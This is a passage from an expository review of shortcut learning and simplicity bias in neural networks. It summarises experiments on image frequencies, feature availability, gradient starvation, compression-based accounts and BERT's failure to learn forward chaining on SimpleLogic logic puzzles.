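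The researchers split each image into waves of different frequencies. They trained networks on the full images, then removed one band of frequencies at a time from the test images and measured how much the accuracy fell. Most of the accuracy depended on a few of the lowest frequencies. The lowest band alone accounted for 28% of the accuracy on ground surfaces and 24% on tissue.

They then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images and trained new networks. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%, though it should have fallen if those frequencies had been the best guide to the class. On images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, accuracy rose by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, where the shapes of objects matter more, the gain on ordinary test images was only 0.6%.

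So a feature that was easier to learn had displaced a more predictive one, as in the noisy slab experiment. But the networks' reliance on low frequencies isn't always a shortcut in this sense. For satellite and galaxy images, removing the low frequencies lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1%, though it still improved accuracy on distorted images by as much as 3% to 7%.

Removing low frequencies affected large pretrained models differently. On images of ground surfaces, it improved DINOv2, an image model with 86 million parameters, by up to 1.5%. The much larger DINOv3 changed little when the first few were removed. CLIP, trained on pairs of images and texts, lost accuracy sharply, which suggests that it depended on the low frequencies and had no good substitute. On tissue images, a small network trained without low frequencies reached 88%, against 84% for the same network trained on full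 images and 90% for a specialised model more than ten times its size.

It is unclear how far simplicity explains these results. A low-frequency component of an image changes slowly from pixel to pixel, whereas a low-frequency function has an output that changes slowly as the whole input changes. The research on ReLU networks concerns functions, and a network could respond in a very complicated way to gradual changes in brightness across an image. Low frequencies also carry most of the contrast in these images, so networks might favour them because they are strong. Şirin and colleagues removed frequencies and then rescaled the images. This eliminated the frequencies competing with the remaining fine detail but also made that detail stronger, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

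### Intended features alongside a shortcut

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned something about the intended feature. In *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees*, Du (2023) changed how digits were paired with photographs, so that automobiles and cats always came with a 1, and dogs and trucks with a 2. The network had to name the object in the photograph. The digit could narrow the choice to two classes, but the network needed the photograph to choose between them.

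In the test set, every kind of photograph appeared with both digits. The network almost always prioritized the digit, and assigned 99.73% of the images with a 1 to either "automobile" or "cat". Its accuracy was 49.24%, close to the 50% maximum for a network that always prioritizes the digit.

But it still distinguished animals from vehicles with 96.83% accuracy. Choosing at random between the two classes that each digit allowed would have given about 50%, because one was an animal and the other a vehicle. The network labelled 99% of the dogs that came with a 1 as cats, and most of the trucks that came with a 1 as automobiles. Du compares the network to a decision tree that splits on the simplest feature first and uses more complex ones to choose among the remaining options.

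This result is compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks relied completely on the digits. In their data, the digit alone was enough to classify every example, so using the photographs could not reduce the error any further. In Du's data, the network couldn't fit the training examples without the photographs. The comparison suggests that a network uses more than the simplest feature when it must do so to fit the training data, but it doesn't show that a network will learn an intended feature that the training data never require.

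Hermann and Lampinen studied that case by trying to read features from the networks' internal activity. When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks represented one of them much more strongly. The other often remained partly readable, though sometimes less so than before training. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) attributes this kind of gap partly to networks learning hard features later and partly to the number of ways they can represent those features. For instance, a network can build "exclusive or" from several combinations of "and", "or" and "not". A weak signal in such a test therefore doesn't necessarily mean the network has ignored the feature.

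Even when the information is present, it can be hard to recover. Du replaced the network's final layer and trained the new one on images in which dogs and cats each appeared with both digits. Accuracy rose from 49.24% to 68.12%, but a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.75%. The earlier layers had apparently lost some of the information needed to tell a dog from a cat.

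## What else causes shortcuts, and how have the causes been tested?

A network can rely more on one feature than another even when the two have equally short descriptions. Suppose two input features each predict a label with a single threshold, but one ranges from −100 to 100 and the other from −1 to 1. The two rules are equally simple, but the feature with the larger range has far more influence on the weighted sums inside an untrained network.

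*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the paper's experiments, the shortcut feature is more available, while the "core" feature is usually more predictive.

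### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data from one shortcut feature and one core feature. Each feature's values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. A larger μ separates the classes better. The feature's sign matches the label 90% of the time when μ is 1.28 and 85% of the time when μ is 1.04.

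To control availability, the researchers multiplied each feature by an amplification factor, a, and spread it over 100 inputs in a random direction. The network received the sum of the two resulting signals. The core feature always had a predictivity of 90%.

The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent. The researchers scored each classifier's reliance on the shortcut from −1 (using only the core feature) to 1 (using only the shortcut). A network's shortcut bias is its score minus the score of the ideal classifier for the same data.

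When two features were equally predictive, ReLU networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks showed little bias, while ReLU and tanh networks showed more, so the effect depends on a nonlinear activation function but isn't specific to ReLU.

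Amplifying a feature changes how steep a function must be to use it. If the core feature is 64 times smaller in the input, a function that relies on it must change 64 times as fast along that direction. The length of the rule doesn't change, and neither does the entropy of the outputs, since both classes are equally common. A preference for slowly varying functions would therefore favour the amplified feature, unlike a preference for short descriptions.

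The researchers also varied availability by passing the core feature through random tanh layers before the network received it. The network had to undo those layers to recover the feature, and it tended to rely on a shortcut that needed less undoing. This kind of availability is much closer to simplicity, because recovering a feature that has passed through more layers takes a more complex function.

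In images, size can have the same effect as amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to predict the label. The network favoured the colour of the larger shape. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when that colour predicted the label less reliably.

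### Linear and ReLU networks in theory

Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks, to explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks. They calculated how rescaling one feature changes the shape of the trained function.

For data of this kind, a wide linear network can learn only one pattern, a particular weighted sum of the features. Rescaling a feature makes the output larger or smaller but doesn't change its shape. The paper's approximation of a ReLU network has two patterns, the same weighted sum and a curved function that gives an input and its negative the same value. Rescaling a feature changes the proportions in which the network mixes these two patterns.

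The shape of the ReLU network's function turns out to be more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature exactly when

a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c,

where s stands for the shortcut and c for the core feature. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, the shortcut needs an amplification about 1.24 times that of the core feature. A shortcut that is right only 60% of the time needs about five times as much. If the features are equally predictive, the more amplified one always wins.

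This result is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, replaces the exact ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation, and assumes that each class has a narrow spread. The two sensitivities also first differ in their ninth derivative, so a small rescaling would reveal almost no difference between the features. The theorem doesn't cover tanh networks, although they showed the bias in experiments.

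### Birds and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied how often the background matched the bird. As the background became more predictive, the network got better at pictures where bird and background agreed and worse at those where they conflicted. An ideal classifier's accuracy would have changed much less. They found the same pattern with photographs of faces, where the network had to predict whether someone had labelled the face "attractive" and smiling was the competing feature.

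These comparisons show that predictivity alone can't account for the networks' behaviour. They don't identify the other cause, because the researchers inferred availability from whatever predictivity didn't explain. To test availability more directly, they made the background harder to use by enlarging the birds, removing patches of background, turning it grey, adding noise or filtering out fine detail. Accuracy on the conflicting pictures generally rose. The changes also affected networks whose lower layers had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, though this earlier training appeared to help.

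This is experimental evidence that the background's visibility matters. But removing most of a lake also removes evidence that the picture shows a lake, so some of these changes may have made the visible background less predictive as well as less available.

### Gradient starvation

Training can turn a feature's small early advantage into a large one. With the cross-entropy loss, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong answer. For two classes, that probability starts at about 0.5. If the network learns a shortcut that gives the correct answer a score of 5, the probability falls to 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007, and the example's effect becomes about 75 times weaker. A feature that predicts the same labels but that the network learns more slowly then receives almost no further training.

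Researchers call this gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2021) develops a theory of it in which a formal measure of a feature's "strength" determines which features are likely to dominate. Hermann and colleagues object that this measure mixes predictivity with availability.

Gradient starvation would explain why a network that can fit every example with a shortcut learns so little else. It is also consistent with Du's finding that networks learned something from the photographs when the digits weren't enough. But shortcuts don't require cross-entropy, because Hermann and colleagues trained their networks with squared error and still found the bias. Squared-error gradients also shrink as the fit improves, so a similar process may have contributed to their result.

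### Wide margins

Another explanation for shortcuts is based on the solution that training approaches in the long run. A classifier's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. If a single weighted sum can separate the classes, gradient descent with cross-entropy slowly moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. The smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every training example a score of at least 1 for the correct class define this boundary.

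Suppose the core feature always equals the label, −1 or 1, and the shortcut always equals three times the label. The smallest suitable weights are 0.1 on the core feature and 0.3 on the shortcut. For a positive example, the core feature contributes 0.1 to the score and the shortcut contributes 0.9. If the shortcut's sign later flips, the score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the classifier predicts the wrong label.

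A few counterexamples in the training data may not help. Suppose we add five examples with the shortcut reversed, and give each one a detail, an extra input of size 10 that no other example has. A weight of 1 on the core feature would still classify everything correctly. But the widest margin comes from weights of about 0.24 on the core feature, 0.25 on the shortcut and 0.15 on each of the five details. The squares of these weights add up to about 0.24, compared with 1 when only the core feature is used. This classifier memorises the five exceptions and misclassifies every new one, much like the networks that Shah and colleagues trained with a noisy simple feature.

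In *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* (2023), Puli and colleagues also trace shortcut learning to gradients and cross-entropy. Neither gradient starvation nor the preference for wide margins requires ReLU units or a prior that favours simple functions, and the invented classifier is linear.

This is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks have little availability bias, because the data differ. In their data, the classes overlap and one boundary is best, so a linear network can make up for a small feature with a large weight. In the invented example, many boundaries fit perfectly, and training has to settle on one.

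### Changing the activation function

Teney and colleagues isolated the simplicity bias by changing the complexity a network is biased toward while keeping the data the same. They multiplied each unit's total input by a constant α before applying the activation function. In untrained tanh, Gaussian and sine networks, a larger α produces more complex functions, as larger weights do.

One study trained small networks on pictures of handwritten digits next to a coloured band. The target was a number between 0 and 1 that rose with both the digit and the intensity of the colour, so either feature was enough to predict it. In one test set only the digit predicted the target, and in another only the colour did.

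With a small α, networks learned the colour more easily. As α increased, they got better at using the digit until α reached an intermediate value, then got worse, which shows that more complexity isn't always better. The researchers explain the peak as the point where the complexity the network is biased towards best matches that of the digit task.

In another experiment, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the network had to decide whether their sum left a small or large remainder when divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the correct answer alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved only the version with 10. They could fit the training data for 7 and 4 perfectly but failed on new examples. Networks with some other activation functions solved all three versions when the researchers tuned α, and the faster-changing versions needed larger values of α.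 Others failed at any α, so matching the overall complexity isn't enough.

Teney and colleagues describe α as a way to imitate larger weights without side effects on training, which seems too strong. A layer's effective weights are α times its actual weights, so with plain gradient descent, doubling α makes each step in the effective weights four times as large for the same gradient with respect to them. The experiments show that α can change which feature a network learns, but it may do so partly by changing how the network trains.

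Teney and colleagues tested whether networks learn complex functions because they start from complex functions, as earlier work had suggested. They took an architecture with a simplicity bias, gave it starting weights that computed a complex function, and trained it. Training did not produce a complex solution. They conclude that the architecture influences both the untrained and the trained function, and that a complex starting function does not itself cause the trained function to be complex.

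### Learning a new activation function

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* uses an algorithm to design the activation function. The function consists of straight segments joining about 50 points, and the algorithm can freely adjust the height of each point. An inner loop trains a network with the current activation function. An outer loop then changes the function to improve the network's results on separate validation data, and training restarts with new random weights.

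The researchers applied this to digit-and-photograph collages like those of Shah and colleagues, but with ten classes. ReLU networks again relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was about 10%, or chance. The researchers then learned one activation function for the digits and another for the photographs, and each shifted the networks towards relying on the intended tile.

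The shift was incomplete. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on them without a competing digit. With enough training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit, so the researchers had to stop training early to keep the benefit. The activation function can affect which feature a network uses, but it doesn't remove the bias towards the easier one.

To learn the activation function for photographs, the experiment's outer loop also used validation data that an ordinary network wouldn't have, in which only the photograph predicted the label. Someone with such data already knows which feature is intended. And because the search could change the function in any way that raised accuracy, something other than complexity may have made the difference. The researchers note that simplicity is only one aspect of an inductive bias. On pictures of house numbers,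 for example, networks with ReLU and learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

They ran the same search on other kinds of task:

| Task | Result with learned activation functions |
|---|---|
| Classifying images | Almost no gain; a search that began from ReLU ended close to GELU |
| Predicting the class number of an image as a quantity | Higher accuracy, together with more complex functions |
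| 16 data sets in table form | Closed the gap between ReLU networks and decision trees |
| Arithmetic with remainders | Reached high accuracy on new examples about ten times sooner in one task |

The first two rows use the same images and differ only in the form of the answer, which suggests that a simplicity bias can suit one version of a problem and hinder another. The tabular datasets also varied, and low complexity worked best on some of them, so ReLU networks already did quite well there.

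### A stronger bias can help

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* reports cases where strengthening the simplicity bias made networks more reliable when conditions changed. If the bias were mainly a source of shortcuts, strengthening it should make them less reliable. The paper tests versions of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, after further training on particular image tasks. In the convolutional versions, the researchers replaced ReLU with smoother functions, which increased the models' response to low frequencies in the images relative to high ones.

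Smoother activation functions raised the accuracy of one of these models, trained on CIFAR-10, from 90.2% to 92.3% on a newer set of similar photographs. On wildlife photographs, a milder change gave the best average results, while a vision transformer did best with a slightly weaker simplicity bias than it started with. The best strength of the bias therefore depended on both the task and the model.

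Although the smoother functions helped on the newer photographs, they cut the same model's accuracy from 41% to 27% under a common attack that makes tiny changes to an image to cause a mistake. This fits Shah and colleagues' suggestion that simplicity bias leaves networks open to such attacks, but it also means that the bias can help one kind of robustness while harming another.

None of these tests includes a planted shortcut, so a gain on new photographs doesn't show that a model relied less on shortcuts. The complexity measurements are also uncertain. The measure from *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, which tracks how much the output varies between pairs of images, showed no consistent trend in CLIP. The researchers therefore had to introduce a new measure based on image frequencies, which concerns the inputs more than the function's overall complexity.

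### Learning as compression

The amount of training data offers another way to test the explanation. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to send the training labels in as few bits as possible to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a model p, then uses its predictions to encode the labels. The total length is

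J(p) = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the length of the model's description and the sum covers all training examples. A label to which the model gave a probability of 1 costs nothing, and one with a probability of ½ costs one bit. L(p) is a fixed cost, while the cost of the labels grows with the amount of data.

Take an invented shortcut that needs 50 bits to describe and errs on 10% of examples. The labels then cost an average of 0.47 bits each. The intended rule needs 500 bits but never errs. A third option is to describe no model and send every label outright, at one bit each. The totals are as follows:

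| Training examples | Labels sent outright | Shortcut | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 bits | 73 bits | 500 bits |
| 300 | 300 bits | 191 bits | 500 bits |
| 5,000 | 5,000 bits | 2,395 bits | 500 bits |

Sending the labels directly, which amounts to memorising them, gives the shortest message up to about 94 examples. The shortcut then gives the shortest message until about 960 examples, when correcting its errors takes up the 450 bits by which its model is shorter than the intended rule. If the shortcut erred on only 1% of examples, the intended rule would need about 5,570 examples to give the shortest message. If the shortcut never erred, the intended rule would never give the shortest message, however much data there was.

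More data can also lead a network away from an intended rule. If the rule is fairly simple but sometimes wrong, a more complicated cue that works only in the training environment may predict the labels better. With enough examples, the better predictions outweigh the cue's longer description. On this account, the network relies on the intended rule only within a certain range of data sizes.

Marty and colleagues tested both cases with a ReLU network that had to classify whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In the first case, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its colour did so 75% of the time. In the second, the shape was right only 85% of the time, and the same colour indicated opposite answers in two environments. A pattern along the edge of the image identified the environment, but the network had to learn 50 patterns for each environment.

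The researchers trained new networks on data sets of different sizes. To identify which feature a network used, they shuffled each feature among the test images, as Shah and colleagues had done. In the first case, networks moved from colour to shape as the data increased. In the second, they relied most on shape at intermediate sizes, then moved to the edge patterns. The switch from colour to shape took less data when the colour was less reliable, and the switch from shape to edge patterns took more data when there were more edge patterns.

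The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the variations. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it covers only models that use one set of features at a time, but real networks changed gradually.

This is strong evidence for a trade-off between ease of learning and predictivity, but weaker evidence that the networks are biased toward short descriptions in a sense independent of ease of learning. To estimate L(p), the researchers trained the same kind of network on each feature separately and added up its excess errors before it had learned the feature. "Simple" therefore means that this network learns the feature from few examples. These separate measurements predict which feature the network relies on when several are present, which is a nontrivial result, but they can't show why one feature is easier to learn than another. Availability, gradient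 descent and the prior could all contribute.

### When an unreliable shortcut helps

According to the compression account, networks should stop using a shortcut sooner if it errs more often. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where the reverse happened. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. They varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer, then tested the networks on examples where it was always wrong.

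The table gives the share of 30 training runs that reached 100% accuracy on this test at some point. An attention head is one of the units in a layer that gather information from other positions.

| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

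A more accurate shortcut made one-layer networks with one head less likely to learn the intended rule, as expected, but made two-layer networks more likely to learn it. A compression argument predicts the opposite for the two-layer networks. With 16,384 training examples, encoding the labels takes about 7,700 bits with a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and 16,384 bits with one that is right half of the time, as in the balanced data. The intended rule would therefore save the most bits in the balanced data, but the two-layer, two-head networks never found it there, so a solution can compress the data best and still be hard for training to reach.

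Chou and Hoang propose that gradient starvation can also help a network learn the true rule after it has learned a shortcut. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no gradient. The exceptions still produce a gradient, which can drive a network with enough capacity to build a circuit for the true rule. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the gradient from the exceptions ended up about 17 times as large as that from the other examples.

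However, a large ratio isn't enough for a network to learn the rule. The one-layer, one-head networks had a ratio of nearly 9 and never learned it. A network stuck on the shortcut would be expected to have a ratio of about 9. If it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 90%, its error is 0.1 on the 90% of examples that fit the shortcut and 0.9 on the 10% that don't. Each exception has nine times the effect, but there are only one-ninth as many exceptions, so the effects of the two groups cancel and the network stays on the shortcut. Chou and Hoang call their evidence for the mechanism correlational.

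The experiment shows that changing the balance of the data changed the outcome. It doesn't show whether the shortcut's gradients mattered or whether learning the shortcut gave the network a useful first step. In the balanced data, the largest number doesn't predict the answer, so the networks had no shortcut to learn and failed at a hard task for some other reason. Learning to tell whether one number is odd may help a network learn to do the same for a sum.

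The benefit of depth was also less general than that of imbalance. In a version with three possible answers, based on the remainder after division by 3, the best one-layer setting succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer setting in 27%. Success could also be temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached 100% at the highest imbalance, but 15 of those later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance.

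## What do networks learn when the task is logical reasoning?

Logic puzzles are a good test of the shortcut argument because a short, exact procedure solves every puzzle correctly. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a transformer language model, on such puzzles. BERT answered almost all new puzzles correctly when they came from the same generator as the training puzzles, but it did little better than guessing on the hardest puzzles from a different generator.

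Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned statistical features, which are summaries of a problem that correlate with the answer but don't determine it. Studies from 2026 have since found training methods that avoid much of this failure.

### SimpleLogic and forward chaining

SimpleLogic is Zhang and colleagues' set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle contains facts ("Alice is happy"), rules ("If happy and calm, then brave") and a query ("Alice is proud?"). The label is True if the query follows from the facts and rules, and False otherwise. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and has up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions. Solving a puzzle doesn't depend on what the adjectives mean.

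A procedure called forward chaining solves every puzzle. It starts with the facts, finds every rule whose conditions all hold, and adds those rules' conclusions to the facts. It repeats this until nothing new appears, then checks whether the query is among the facts. For a True query, the puzzle's depth is the number of rounds the shortest proof needs. SimpleLogic includes depths from 0, where the query is already a fact, to 6.

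### BERT can represent the procedure

BERT failed even though its architecture can carry out forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues chose weights by hand to prove that a BERT model with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic puzzle that needs at most n − 2 steps. The standard 12-layer version can therefore handle up to ten steps.

In their construction, the first layer turns the text into a list of rules, each with three slots for conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a code for an adjective and a number for its truth value. Facts become rules whose conditions always hold, and rules with fewer than three conditions get extra ones that are always true.

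Each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. Attention lets every condition find the conclusions that have the same adjective and copy their truth value. The result is at least 0.8 if one of those conclusions is already true, and at most 0.2 if none is. If s is the sum of a rule's three values, the layer then computes

10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1; otherwise, s is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0. Two ReLU units are therefore enough to apply a rule. BERT uses GELU, but a GELU unit with large inputs behaves almost exactly like a ReLU unit. When the researchers built this network, it solved every puzzle up to depth 10 using only a small part of BERT's parameters.

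### Two ways to generate puzzles

Choosing uniformly from all possible puzzles would give a very narrow data set, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues instead used two methods that cover all sizes:

- **Rule-priority** sampling picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and uses forward chaining to find the label.
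- **Label-priority** sampling first decides which adjectives are true and which are false, then draws facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

Either method can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, though with different probabilities. The researchers generated 560,000 puzzles with each method, 80,000 for each depth. They trained one BERT model on each set and a third on a mixture of both. They then tested the third model on LP*, a variant of label-priority sampling that tends to give queries more alternative proofs.

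| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
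| Both | LP* | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Forward chaining works equally well on all these puzzles, so a network that had learned it would not lose accuracy when the generator changed. The model trained on label-priority puzzles also did worse on rule-priority puzzles of depth 2 than on those of depth 6. If BERT had learned forward chaining but run out of steps, the deepest puzzles would be the hardest, so a lack of steps does not seem to explain its errors.

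### Counting rules instead of chaining them

The number of rules is one of the simplest statistical features. Adding a rule can create new proofs without removing existing ones, so if the facts and adjectives stay the same, puzzles with more rules are more likely to be True. In the rule-priority data, 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules were True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in label-priority puzzles and in uniformly sampled ones. They argue that it will appear in any data set not deliberately built to avoid it. But the exact relationship differs between generators, so a cut-off that works well for one can fail for another.

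Counting rules and forward chaining can easily disagree, as in these two small puzzles:

| | Puzzle with two rules | Puzzle with eight rules |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | happy, calm, kind | happy |
| Rules | happy and calm → brave; brave → proud | happy → calm; brave → proud; kind → proud; calm and brave → kind; happy and kind → brave; calm and kind → proud; proud → brave; brave and kind → proud |
| Query | proud | proud |
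| Forward chaining | True | False |
| "True if there are more than five rules" | False | True |

In the two-rule puzzle, forward chaining derives "brave" and then "proud". In the eight-rule puzzle, it derives "calm" and then stops. "Brave", "kind" and "proud" could each follow from one of the others, but nothing establishes any of them to begin with.

To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, the researchers made a balanced version of the rule-priority data. They generated about 5.6 million puzzles and discarded some so that True and False were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. The balanced data set had the same size and distribution of rule counts as the original.

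At depth 6, the original model's accuracy was 95.5% on ordinary rule-priority puzzles but 88.3% on balanced ones. A new model trained on the balanced data scored 97.0% on the ordinary puzzles and 94.4% on the balanced ones. On label-priority puzzles, it scored 68.1%, compared with the original model's 57.3%. Balancing this feature helped, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap to the 99.0% scored by the model trained on label-priority puzzles.

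Balancing several features at once soon requires generating far more puzzles than can be kept. Among rule-priority puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% are True. The share rises to 97.5% when the average number of adjectives per rule also falls within a certain narrow range, and to 99.1% when there are also exactly 58 rules. In that last group, only 9 puzzles in 1,000 are False, so a balanced set can keep 18 of the 1,000. The researchers would have to generate about 56 times as many puzzles as they keep, and other combinations of features could require even more. They conclude that nobody can find and remove all such features, which makes it difficult to learn reasoning from data.

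### Is this a simplicity bias?

Zhang and colleagues don't test for a bias towards simple functions. They don't measure the complexity of what BERT learned, change the strength of a bias, or compare features that predict the label equally well but differ in complexity. They suggest that some of the features may be too complicated for people to construct. A network that used any pattern it could find, simple or not, might have produced the same results.

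The theory of untrained ReLU networks also applies only loosely. BERT had already trained on a large amount of ordinary text before it began to learn logic, so its weights were not random. Both labels are also common in the data, so a preference for low entropy gives little reason to expect counting instead of forward chaining. If a simplicity bias caused the failure, it must have favored some other kind of simplicity.

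### Low-degree solutions

The low-degree bias that Abbe and colleagues found, a preference for functions with little weight on long products, could lead a network to count.

Take the parity of four bits written as −1 and +1, which equals x₁x₂x₃x₄. Suppose the training data contain only strings with at most one −1. Parity is then +1 if there is no −1 and −1 if there is one, and this much simpler function fits the data perfectly:

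x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3.

The function contains no products. Its output depends only on the number of −1s in the string and is negative whenever there is at least one. For a string with two −1s, it gives −3, while the parity is +1. It gives the wrong sign for 7 of the 11 unseen strings. Abbe and colleagues use a result of this kind to explain why models trained on short problems often fail on longer ones.

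Abbe and colleagues also propose using this preference to reduce the training needed. Their schedule starts with inputs that contain few −1s and gradually adds inputs with more, so the network can learn the long products in stages.

In SimpleLogic, the number of rules is a sum with one term per rule, so it has degree 1. A proof works only if all its facts and rules are present, so checking it means computing a product with one factor for each of them. A bias towards low degree should therefore favour counting rules. This is only an analogy, because the theorems compare functions that fit all the training data, and counting rules does not.

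The theorems also assume inputs made of bits, whereas BERT's inputs are words. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) reports that several effects weaken the low-degree bias when the inputs aren't Boolean. It does not establish what else determines which solutions transformers tend to learn, but suggests that similar training examples may be one influence.

### Low sensitivity and steep minima

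Transformers also favour functions with low average sensitivity, which *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* describes as a discrete version of smoothness. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) explains part of this preference by showing that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be in a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights sharply increase the loss.

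A simplified example shows why. Suppose a network gives equal attention to each of 100 bits, so that its answer can depend only on the share of 1s. The correct answer for a majority vote changes once, when the share passes 0.5, while the correct answer for parity changes every time the share moves by 0.01.

Suppose a small error in one weight makes the share appear 2% too large. A string with 50 ones then looks like a string with 51. The majority vote is wrong only for strings with exactly 50 ones, which make up about 8% of random strings. Parity is wrong for almost every random string, because nearly all of them have between 25 and 74 ones, and in that range the error adds about one to the apparent count. With 1,000 bits, an error of 0.2% has the same effect on parity.

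The paper's measurements of trained transformers match this. As the strings got longer, the loss around the solution became steeper for parity but changed little for majority. Training moves the weights in small steps, so it can easily miss or overshoot a solution that only a very narrow range of weights can produce.

Random weights are also unlikely to fall in such a narrow range. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely compute functions with low sensitivity on some inputs. They conclude that transformers can't learn functions, such as the parity of all the bits, that have no low-sensitivity inputs.

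This result doesn't cover SimpleLogic, where many puzzles have low sensitivity. For instance, if the query is one of the facts, adding or removing rules never changes the answer.

Average sensitivity doesn't clearly favour counting over forward chaining either. Suppose we describe a puzzle by one bit for each possible fact and rule, with +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. Adding a fact or rule can turn a False label into True but never the reverse. For any function f with this property, the average of f(x)·xᵢ equals the share of inputs for which flipping bit i changes the output. Adding these shares for all the bits gives

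average sensitivity = average of f(x)·(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

This is largest when f(x) always has the same sign as the sum, which makes f a majority vote. Under this encoding, no set of logical consequences can be more sensitive than checking whether more than half of the possible facts and rules are present. A bias towards low average sensitivity would therefore not push a network towards that kind of counting. The calculation weights all combinations of facts and rules equally, which neither generator does, so the comparison could differ on the actual puzzles.

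The number of steps that must run in sequence may be a more relevant measure. A network can count all the rules at once, but forward chaining must finish one round before starting the next. This would explain why the model trained on rule-priority puzzles did worse on deeper label-priority ones, but not why the model trained on label-priority puzzles showed the opposite pattern.

### Learning to deduce without writing out the steps

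Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, returned to these puzzles with small transformers trained from scratch. They wanted the networks to reason implicitly, giving the answer immediately without writing out any steps. They trained the networks on rule-priority puzzles and tested them on label-priority ones.

The researchers first made the statistical features less predictive of the label by pairing each puzzle with a very similar one that had the opposite label. In the eight-rule puzzle above, for example, replacing "kind → proud" with "calm → proud" would make the query True, but the puzzle would still have eight rules, four of which conclude "proud". In the actual data, these pairs reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the label from 0.277 to 0.019.

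They made two other changes. The networks also practised writing out forward chaining, using the same weights but without seeing those steps when they answered directly. And every part of the puzzle could use information from every other part, as in BERT, whereas the original design read only from left to right. The table shows the accuracy of direct answers on puzzles up to depth 6:

| Training | Layers | Rule-priority puzzles | Label-priority puzzles |
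|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8 | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| Labels and paired puzzles | 8 | 55.7% | 58.2% |
| Labels and written steps | 8 | 92.6% | 66.3% |
| Labels, written steps and full view of the puzzle | 8 | 98.4% | 81.0% |
| All three changes | 8 | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| All three changes | 48 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

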